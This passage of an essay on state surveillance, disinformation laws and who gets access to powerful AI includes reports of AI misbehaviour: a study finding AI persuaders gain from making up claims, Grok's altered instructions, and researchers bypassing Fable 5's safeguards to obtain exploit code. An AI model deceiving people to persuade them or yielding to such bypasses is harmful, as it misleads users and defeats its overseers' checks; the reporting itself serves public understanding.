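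OpenAI cited a Brazilian case as evidence that referrals help. It passed information about a farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the child's life. The man's lawyer denies the accusation and complains that investigators received only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Without those replies, a judge may find it hard to tell a plan from a fantasy that the chatbot encouraged.

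British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and the province's attorney general complained that the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). So a private company chooses which users the police hear about and, unless a court intervenes, how much officials see.

Governments have meanwhile been making more requests for user data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 309 requests in the second half of 2025, of which 75 sought the content of conversations or other user material. The company disclosed data in response to 62 of those 75. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 794 requests for the first half of 2026, including 146 for content. Growth in the number of users may explain some of the increase. Police can now obtain records that OpenAI keeps partly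 to enforce its own rules, either by requesting them or because OpenAI volunteers them.

The known referrals concern threats of ordinary violence, and a biological attack would be harder to recognise. Somebody who plans to shoot people may write about anger, weapons and victims, but a person planning to grow a virus may spend months asking technical questions that resemble a student's. Requiring a risk to be "imminent" is also awkward for a project that could take a year. To catch such a person early, a company would have to report people on weaker signs, and it would then report many more innocent people.

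### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a country of 50 million people contains 10 who are planning a biological attack. The government applies a test to everyone that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people. The test flags about 10 attackers and 50,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 5,000 is an attacker. The ratio is this low because innocent people outnumber attackers by five million to one.

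A country could feasibly investigate a list of 50,000 people, since about 230 investigators could do it in a year if each case took one working day. The harm depends mostly on what the police do with the list. Having a clerk compare a name with a purchase record hardly troubles anyone, but an innocent person held in custody for 54 days could lose their job.

The example also assumes that the government runs the test only once. If it ran the test every day, and the errors were independent from day to day, it would flag about 15 million innocent people at least once in a year. In practice, the test would wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as virologists and crime novelists, so the total would be lower but those people would be under constant suspicion.

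A second test can help enormously, and so can starting with fewer people:

| Procedure | Attackers found | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test on all 50 million | 9.9 | 50,000 |
| A second, independent test of equal quality on those flagged | 9.8 | 50 |
| A second test that clears only 80% of the innocent people flagged | 9.8 | 10,000 |
| One test on 50,000 people with relevant skills or purchases, who include 8 of the attackers | 7.9 | 50 |

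The second test works this well only if it relies on different evidence from the first. A reviewer who reads the same messages that the software flagged may also wrongly suspect a novelist. A search of DNA orders would be more likely to clear him, because he has probably never placed one.

Starting with a list of 50,000 people removes 99.9% of the false alarms and spares everyone else from scrutiny, but it misses two attackers not on the list. Those two might be the self-taught beginners whom AI is expected to make dangerous. The more AI reduces the need for training and special equipment, the more attackers a list of trained people and equipment buyers will miss.

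Nobody could verify the 99% figure, either, because the test's designers would need to try it on many known attackers, and there have been very few bioterrorists. Systems that detect child abuse images have far more examples to work with. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026 alone. Its new image classifier sends 48% fewer images to human reviewers than the old system and finds about as many abusive ones, according to company tests described in Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. A 48% cut in the biological example would still leave about 26,000 innocent people on the list.

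### Two American programmes

The United States has tried both broad and targeted surveillance against terrorism, and one independent body has examined the results of each. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting the records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts could search from a number only after one of 22 officials found reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. They could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts' contacts, and one step beyond. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach about a million numbers.

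The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. The Board, an independent bipartisan agency with access to classified records, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

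The programme gave investigators extra leads on people they already suspected and helped them establish that some foreign plots had no American connection. The Board thought the leads largely duplicated the FBI's own work, and it doubted that ruling out a domestic threat justified collecting everyone's phone records. Two of the five members disagreed with its recommendation to end the programme.

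The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was much more favourable about Section 702, a law that allows the government to collect the content of emails and calls when the target is a foreigner abroad. Its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) called the information "valuable and effective". It said the programme had identified previously unknown people involved in terrorism and had a "key role in discovering and disrupting specific terrorist plots" (quoted in FedScoop). According to The Washington Times (2014), the Board reviewed about 20 cases in which the information supported an existing investigation and about 30 others in which it first alerted investigators.

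Under Section 702, agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with a target, and can search them later. The Board considered the core of the programme reasonable but thought some of these practices came close to the constitutional limit.

The comparison gives some support to the view that targeted surveillance works and mass surveillance doesn't, but the two programmes also differed in that only analysts under Section 702 could read what people wrote. AI might make records of a whole population more useful than they were in 2014, but it cannot create evidence that the records lack. Both programmes looked for terrorist networks through their communications, but a lone scientist like the one the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters might not discuss his plans with anyone.

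### Covid systems and their other uses

The Board saw no evidence of intentional abuse in either programme, but it warned that a store of everyone's phone records invites "mission creep". Several governments built similar stores during the Covid pandemic, and these are a better test of whether health surveillance stays within its purpose.

In China, a coloured code on each person's phone determined where they could go. A green code let them board a train or enter a shop, while a red one could send them into quarantine. In June 2022, people whose savings were frozen in rural banks in Henan province travelled to the city of Zhengzhou to protest, and their codes turned red. Asia Financial reported that an official investigation found two officials from the city's epidemic control headquarters had decided "without authorisation" to turn 1,317 depositors' codes red. It also found that three others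 had carried out their orders. One of the two lost his Communist Party standing, and the others received demerits.

This was an unusually efficient form of function creep. Police normally have to find protesters and turn them back, but here officials could largely do this by changing a database entry, which took effect at every station and shop that checked the codes. The government treated this as an offence. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, in a state newspaper, described it as an abuse of power for "non-epidemic reasons". However, the penalties had limited effect. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that in early July more depositors found their codes had turned red, and that many of the codes turned green again as soon as their owners called the city's hotline.

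Singapore's TraceTogether system recorded which phones and tokens had been close to one another, and the government assured people that it would use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021, when almost 80% of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data under the ordinary law on criminal investigations. They had already tried to use it in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. This limited police access, but it also gave clear legal approval to a use that the government had ruled out when it asked people to sign up.

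Israel did the opposite and used security surveillance for public health. In March 2020 the government used emergency regulations to let the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, trace infections with phone data it already held for counterterrorism. The Supreme Court ruled in April that this required legislation, which parliament passed in July. In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to patients who would not cooperate with human contact tracers. The government revived it for a few days that November, when the Omicron variant appeared.

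The tracking was also less accurate than asking people whom they had met. Israel's state comptroller reported in October 2020 that 3.5% of the contacts the Shin Bet identified turned out to be infected, compared with 24% of those human tracers found, partly because phone data cannot show whether a wall separated two people. The courts eventually curbed the health programme but left the underlying database in place. In May 2021 the Shin Bet texted Palestinians, accusing them of violence at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, and some recipients denied any part in it.

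### Emergency powers and democratic decline

These cases can show that governments sometimes misuse emergency systems, but not how often emergencies harm democracy. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency, which lets leaders bypass some of the usual limits on their power. If a democracy otherwise had a 4% chance of beginning to erode in a given year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 7%.

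The estimate is less precise than it looks. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59%, using the same number of countries and the same years. Lührmann and Rooney explained in Good Authority that the 59% figure accounts for differences in factors such as economic development and inequality.

Neither figure proves that emergencies cause the decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an economic collapse could lead to both an emergency and an attack on democracy. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this when they compared a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. The Israel Democracy Institute dates the start of Hungary's rapid decline to 2010, when Viktor Orbán took office, ten years before he obtained powers to rule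 by decree during the pandemic. Those powers cannot have started the decline, though they may have contributed to it.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* covers 853 emergency declarations and identifies 115, or 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. More surprisingly, governments that needed a second legislative chamber to approve the emergency were also more likely to do so. This may be because stricter rules are easier to break, or because leaders who expect a refusal don't ask. Most emergencies in the data were lawful, so a legal test alone would not have stopped them from damaging democracy.

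These studies cover emergency powers in general, and most of those powers had nothing to do with disease or AI. The studies justify some suspicion of a government that asks for surveillance powers in a crisis, but they do not show how much a wastewater programme, or even a phone-tracking programme, would add to the risk.

### Programmes that ended

Surveillance powers sometimes end, as the NSA's bulk collection of phone records did after about 14 years. For most of that time, the programme operated under a secret court order. Judges renewed the order roughly every 90 days, about 30 times in all, after hearing only from the government. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme's existence in June 2013, and the Oversight Board recommended ending it seven months later. A year after that, the digital rights group EFF noted that the government still hadn't done so. Congress banned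 bulk collection in June 2015, when the law behind the programme was due to expire and members had to vote in public on whether to keep it.

The replacement left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request the ones it needed. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the new system had cost $100 million over four years and produced only two unique leads. The NSA had already shut it down. The expiry date mattered in this case because the public by then knew what the programme did and had an independent assessment of its value, neither of which it had at the earlier deadlines.

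Most contact-tracing systems closed too. Australia made it a crime to use data from its COVIDSafe app for anything except contact tracing, and switched the app off in August 2022, after it had found only two infected people whom human tracers had missed. Singapore shut TraceTogether down in 2023 and deleted the data, apart from records connected with the murder case. These systems had become expensive and unpopular, and they were easier to give up because officials no longer needed them to reopen shops and schools. Some police would have defended a system that had also become good at catching burglars or tracking protesters.

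Apple and Google prevented some of these disputes by designing a system that held less data. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth and stored the ones they received. If a user tested positive, she could choose to publish the codes her phone had sent. Other phones downloaded those codes and checked them against their own records, so neither the companies nor the government learned who had met whom. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the app for England and Wales, which used this design, prevented about 280,000 to 600,000 infections in its first three months.

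Germany had both kinds of system. Its official app used the Apple and Google design and could not produce a list of a restaurant's customers. Many restaurants also used Luca, a commercial app that recorded customers' contact details so that health officials could reach them after an outbreak. After a man died from a fall outside a restaurant in Mainz in 2021, the police got the local health office to request the details of customers who had been there, as if there had been an infection. The police obtained the data of 21 possible witnesses, and prosecutors later admitted that there was no legal basis for this.

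Some governments resented this protection. Britain first built an app that would have sent data to a central database, but Apple's limits on Bluetooth made it work badly on iPhones, and the government switched to the companies' design. Two firms had in effect overruled an elected government on how to fight a disease. The result was good for privacy, but the public had no vote on it and could not have reversed it.

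A design that leaves data on people's phones would also do little to help find an attacker. It works because users want to know whether they have been exposed and agree to take part, but someone preparing a pathogen would turn it off. Investigators would need records the attacker doesn't control, such as DNA orders or a company's chat logs, and those can be misused in the same way as Luca's. The threat also has no obvious end. Covid systems closed when governments stopped treating the disease as an emergency, but governments won't be able to declare that people can no longer make a virus.

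## Government control in response to disinformation

No test can identify disinformation the way a laboratory test can identify a dangerous virus. A government that wants to suppress disinformation must first decide which claims are true, including claims about itself.

Disinformation also brings wide and narrow access to AI into their most direct conflict. Wide access to persuasive AI can let anyone flood public debate with falsehoods, while narrow access can let the few who own it steer that debate. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed because the answers were so odd, but they might have missed a subtler change.

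### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

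Compared with the control group, AI moved people's views by about 13 points. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still moved views by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

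The human persuaders' disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. This limit cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at telling which claims were false. A dishonest persuader therefore loses little persuasiveness by making things up.

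In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid, and most voters would not argue with a stranger's chatbot for 14 minutes.

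The number of people a persuader can reach may therefore matter more than the persuader's skill. If a campaign got 2% of voters to have one such conversation, and each voter's agreement was still 1.9 points higher months later, average opinion would move by 0.04 points. If a chatbot that half the country already used had the same effect on each user, average opinion would move by almost a full point. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add to the effect.

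This arithmetic favours whoever already has an audience, such as a large AI company or a government that can give it orders. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that even if rival campaigns have equal access to a model, its developer can decide which positions it will produce arguments for. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

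### Elections so far

Researchers have found much less effect on real elections than these experiments might suggest. More than half the world's population lived in countries that held major elections in 2024, but *Generative Propaganda* (2025) notes that deceptive AI content was more limited than researchers had expected. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that most of the rest would have been cheap to make without AI.

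Ireland had a more serious case in October 2025. Days before the presidential election, a fake news broadcast showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. The video may have lost her some votes, but she still won with 63%.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to reduce trust in elections and the media than to change how much people like a candidate. Campaigns also use AI openly, and have spent nearly $80 million broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 US election cycle. *Generative Propaganda* describes two methods that are harder to see: rewriting the same message many times so that it seems to come from many people, and tailoring messages to narrow audiences.

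These results don't rule out that AI could change an election. In experiments that Lin and colleagues published in 2025, a chatbot moved opposition voters by about ten points on a 100-point scale in Canada and Poland, and likely Trump voters by about four in the United States. Researchers can't observe private conversations with a chatbot the way they can count fake videos on a public platform. So far, though, governments that restrict speech to protect elections from AI are responding mostly to predicted harm.

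In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The documents the government released did not show how many votes the campaign had changed. The court may have prevented a foreign government from choosing a president, but it also discarded more than nine million votes.

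### Criminal laws against false news

The harshest response to disinformation is to criminalize it. In October 2022, Turkey made it a crime to publicly spread false information about security, public order or health, if the sole aim is to cause fear or panic and the act is likely to disturb the peace. The penalty is one to three years in prison, increased by half if offenders hide their identity.

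In December 2022 the journalist Sinan Aygül was the first person jailed under the law. He had reported an allegation that police officers and soldiers had sexually abused a girl, then withdrawn the story and apologised for not checking it with the authorities. A court sentenced him to ten months. His report may have been wrong, but reporters will rarely expose officials if they can publish such allegations only after officials confirm them. In 2023 the Constitutional Court refused to annul the law.

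Russia's law is harsher. Eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, parliament set a penalty of up to 15 years in prison for spreading "knowingly false information" about the armed forces. There is also less doubt about whose version of events counts, because courts generally treat the Defence Ministry's account as the truth. Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow councillor, was sentenced to seven years for objecting to a children's drawing competition while, he said, children were dying in Ukraine.

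A law that targets AI can work in the same way. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) describes how the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí banned the intentional spread of AI-generated disinformation, with an exception for journalism. In May 2026, the authorities used the law to detain two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. Realistic fakes make such a claim more believable even when a recording is real, and the law let the authorities act on the claim before anyone had established whether the video was real.

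False-news charges account for only some of the journalists in prison. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* counted 330 jailed journalists on 1 December 2025, of whom 61% faced "anti-state" charges such as terrorism. It describes three in Venezuela whom the authorities accused of false news, but gives no worldwide total for that charge. The committee's 2020 census found that 34 of 274 jailed journalists faced false-news charges.

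Governments that want to imprison a reporter evidently have other laws to use. But a single-day count omits people whom the police arrest and release during the year, and those who stop reporting out of fear. The Committee to Protect Journalists also records new false-news penalties in Kyrgyzstan in 2025, and the arrest of a Senegalese commentator in February 2026 over remarks about a crackdown on student protests. Reporters Without Borders notes in *National Security as a Weapon Against Journalism* (2026) that the more vaguely a law is worded, the easier it is to use against journalists.

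### Corrections, removals and official fact-checks

A government can get a post corrected or removed much faster by issuing an order than by going to trial. Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets any minister order a correction to a false statement of fact if the minister considers the order in the public interest. The author usually has to put a notice beside the post with a link to the government's version. Ministers can also order the statement removed, and anyone who disobeys an order can go to prison.

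A correction is milder than a prison sentence because readers can compare the two versions. But a statement counts as false if it is misleading even "in part", which could apply to a great deal of political argument, and citizens cannot use the law to correct a minister. The first four orders went to two opposition politicians, an opposition party and a website critical of the government. Recipients must obey an order before appealing, first to the minister and then to the High Court. In 2021 the country's top court rejected most of a challenge by an opposition party and a news site, but set aside part of one order.

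India relies more on removal. Under rules from February 2026, platforms must label AI-generated content prominently and take down within three hours anything the authorities flag, down from 36. Vesteinsson warns that three hours leaves little time to assess a complaint, so platforms will tend to remove the post. Labels restrict speech less, but they may not make AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found no reduction in persuasiveness from labelling.

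India also tried official fact-checking, with a 2023 rule that would have let a government unit mark posts about the government's business as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such a post online would have risked losing its legal protection from lawsuits over users' posts. The rule was close to the false "fact-checking" system that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, except that people would have done the checking. The Supreme Court suspended the unit in March 2024, and the Bombay High Court struck the rule down that September.

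AI could let such a unit check every post, but only against a set of approved sources, so whoever chose the sources would decide most disputes in advance. The software would also make many mistakes. If 1% of 10 million daily posts were false, and the software caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 585,000 posts a day, and about 85% of them would not be false.

### Monitoring and identity checks

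The British government set up its Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019. The unit looked for misleading stories on social media, partly through contractors that used AI, and reported some posts to the platforms, but it could not order their removal. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch revealed that government units had recorded criticism of pandemic policy by journalists, academics and members of parliament. The government replied that the Counter Disinformation Unit tracked themes, not individuals, and never referred posts by journalists or politicians to platforms. It later renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team.

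Both sides of the debate can cite the riots of August 2024. A false rumour that the killer of three girls in Southport was a Muslim asylum seeker helped to start the riots, in which crowds attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. Officials had good reason to watch how the rumour spread. But emails published by a US congressional committee in 2025 showed that officials had also contacted TikTok about posts on "two-tier" policing, the claim that police treat some groups more leniently. This claim is mostly a political opinion rather than a false statement of fact.

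In the United States, two states and several social media users sued the federal government because officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid and elections. The dispute was about when a request becomes a threat. Lower courts ruled that some officials had probably violated the right to free speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the request for an injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown that the officials' pressure was likely to harm them in the future. It did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Relying on courts has a general weakness, because a user whose post is deleted after an official's private request may be unable to show who was responsible.

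The Trump administration ordered an end to what it called federal censorship in January 2025 and closed several offices that dealt with disinformation, but it continued to monitor online speech. Vesteinsson reports that federal agents extensively surveilled online activists who responded to immigration raids in Minnesota, and that the authorities prosecuted online journalists for whom the protests were a subject of coverage. The government had also been reviewing foreign students' posts under a program called "Catch and Revoke". Closing a disinformation unit therefore does little to limit surveillance if other agencies can read the same posts for other reasons.

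Requiring people to prove their identity online could reduce the number of fake accounts, including those run by AI. It would also make every other law against speech easier to enforce, because police could look up an anonymous critic's name instead of having to work out who the critic is. China has required internet users to register under their real names since at least 2012. A bill that Turkey's parliament passed in April 2026 would keep children under 15 off social media by checking everyone's age through the government's digital identity system. Vesteinsson warns that this would in effect link all accounts to real names.

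Identity checks run by private companies also put personal data at risk. A breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord may have exposed 70,000 photographs of government IDs. Cryptographic methods could in principle let people prove that they are human, or old enough, without revealing who they are. These methods would block many fake accounts but would not give the police a list of names, which may make them less attractive to some governments.

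### What chatbots may say

China regulates chatbots' answers as well as people's posts. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A 2024 technical standard set a test for compliance. Developers had to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. They also had to keep 500 questions that it should answer, some on Chinese politics and history, and it could refuse no more than 5% of these. To pass, a model had to give acceptable answers about politics instead of avoiding the subject altogether.

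Researchers have examined the results mostly in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested its R1 model by asking it in Chinese to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics, then repeating the questions without mentioning China to see what changed. In some cases the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) found that R1 usually gave ready-made nationalistic replies to questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests.

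*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls an outright refusal "hard" censorship and an evasive answer "soft" censorship. Users can tell that a refusal withholds something, but they may mistake an evasive answer for a complete one.

Some of this censorship comes from filters on the company's servers, which people avoid if they run the model themselves. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites evidence that R1's censorship also appears in other languages and carries over to models that developers distil from it. Developers abroad could therefore pass on the Chinese government's restrictions without intending to. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature in DeepSeek-R1 and in Qwen3, another Chinese model, that the researchers associate with alignment to the Chinese government. They wrote 30 neutral questions on subjects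 such as Taiwan and press freedom to test how the feature affected the models' answers.

Open weights let people undo some of this censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. This version helps people who can obtain it and who know that the original left things out. Most people in China use approved services, where they cannot retrain the model or compare it with other versions.

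Democratic governments can also influence the output of language models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covers government purchases, not what the public may use, so it is much narrower than China's rules. But a company that wants government contracts might find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

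### The Digital Services Act

Supporters of regulation argue that platforms already control what people hear by promoting some posts and burying others for commercial reasons that they don't have to explain. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, tries to let users challenge those decisions. Platforms must tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal, and users can take a dispute to an independent body or a court. The Act doesn't ban false statements, and it prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post.

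Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections and free expression, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors check this work, and approved researchers can access the services' data. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Critics respond that a fine this large and a duty this vague will make platforms remove lawful posts to be safe. The Commission is also a political body. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, sent a public letter to Musk, the owner of X, warning him about harmful content hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on the platform. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues. The Act gave him no power to stop the interview, but a company facing an investigation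 might treat such a letter as a threat. In December 2025 the US government banned Breton and four European campaigners from entering the country and accused them of censorship.

The Commission's first fine under the Act fits the supporters' account better. That same month, it fined X €120 million for misleading users about which accounts it had verified, keeping an inadequate record of its advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these findings required the Commission to decide whether a post was true. But the investigation took two years, which is too slow to protect an election. The Commission also opened a case against TikTok over Romania's election. That case comes closer to political speech because the Commission has to judge whether the company did enough about manipulation.

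The Act is less suited to persuasion by chatbots because only one person sees a false claim in a private conversation, while other users can see and report a false post. Regulators could ask developers to test their models for accuracy and political bias and publish the results, which would reveal more about the models without anyone reading users' conversations.

### Who decides what is false

| Measure | Who decides what is false | Role of the courts | Does it cover the government's own falsehoods? |
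|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's 2019 law | A minister | Appeal after the order takes effect | No, since only ministers can start the process |
| Turkey's 2022 law | Prosecutors and judges | Trial, but a suspect may be jailed first | On paper, if a prosecutor is willing to act |
| Russia's 2022 law | In practice, the Defence Ministry | Trial, with little independence | No |
| India's fact-checking unit | The government, about its own business | A court struck it down | No |
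| China's rules for chatbots | Regulators, and developers who try to satisfy them | Little practical role | No |
| Britain's monitoring unit | Officials flag posts and platforms decide | Hard to challenge, because there is no order | No |
| Digital Services Act | Platforms, unless the content is illegal | Companies and users can both go to court | Partly, since platforms' duties extend to official accounts |

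The most consistent gap, shown in the last column, is that only one of these measures, the Digital Services Act, gives the public a practical remedy when the government lies, although a government's falsehoods may reach more people than anyone else's. The Act only affects what platforms do with an official's posts, so people still depend on journalists, opposition parties and independent statistical offices to expose the lie, and false-news laws can weaken all three.

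Court review helps most when a judge can rule before an order restricting content takes effect. An appeal that succeeds a year after an election cannot restore the audience a candidate lost. Judges cannot review every post, but they could review the few orders that matter most, such as those against candidates and journalists in the weeks before a vote.

The form of the order also affects how much damage a mistake can do. If a minister wrongly attaches a correction to a post, readers can still see the original and may eventually learn that the minister was wrong. If a platform deletes the post, the mistake is harder to discover. When a developer trains a chatbot to avoid a subject, there is no original for readers to find, and those who rely on the chatbot may never learn that there was a dispute.

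## Who decided which users were trusted in 2026

Whoever controls access to a powerful AI model can favour their allies, much as officials who decide which statements are false can protect themselves from criticism. In 2026 AI companies and the US government repeatedly chose who could use models that are very good at breaking into computer systems. Their choices are the best evidence so far of how restricted access works in practice.

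Five questions help test whether a selection process is fair: who chose the users, what criteria they published, whether a rejected applicant could appeal, whom they left out, and whether the restriction ended. Published criteria let outsiders check that similar applicants got the same answer. An appeal to someone independent matters most when the person deciding has quarrelled with the applicant. If a restriction has an end date, officials must justify it again to keep it, as they had to with the NSA's collection of phone records.

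### Two companies, two lists

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that could use the model for defence, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

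The security case for limiting access was strong. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other AI developers to have similarly capable models soon, so it wanted to give the makers of important software a head start. By June, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

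Some experts thought Anthropic exaggerated how unusual Mythos was. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the founder of the security company AISLE showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But Mythos had also exploited that flaw without human help, which is a more dangerous skill than detecting it.

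Anthropic chose the partners itself. It let open-source maintainers apply but published no general procedure for everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access. This favours well-connected organisations, which do not necessarily have the most vulnerable software.

OpenAI admitted far more people. On 23 April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber through Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for thousands of verified defenders. The Next Web describes the model as less capable than Mythos at finding flaws, so OpenAI had less reason to be strict. OpenAI also has Daybreak, a smaller consortium like Glasswing, for its cybersecurity model.

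In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Officials feared misuse, and outsiders had already obtained unauthorised access to the model. Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power. More users might have slowed the service for government agencies already using it, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports. The worry about computing power suggests that officials wanted to protect the government's own access as well as keep the model from attackers.

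The objection did not last long. On 2 June, after several weeks of discussions with partners and the government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice of partners more clearly than the company had in April. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

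### The June order

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a formal role in choosing users. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced hacking ability. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and could work with officials to select those partners. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide how capable a model must be to count as covered.

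The administration had considered making government approval mandatory, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It also cut the early access period from 90 days to 30. White House adviser David Sacks praised this change because companies could comply without delaying their releases. The order could widen access in some cases, since it tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

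The order rules out a compulsory licence for new models, but this limit applies only to the section on covered models. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that officials kept off a list could not rely on the order in court.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The government used one of its existing powers ten days later. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, but had given Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

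The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

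Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had taken no action against. If this is right, officials held Anthropic to a stricter standard than its main competitor.

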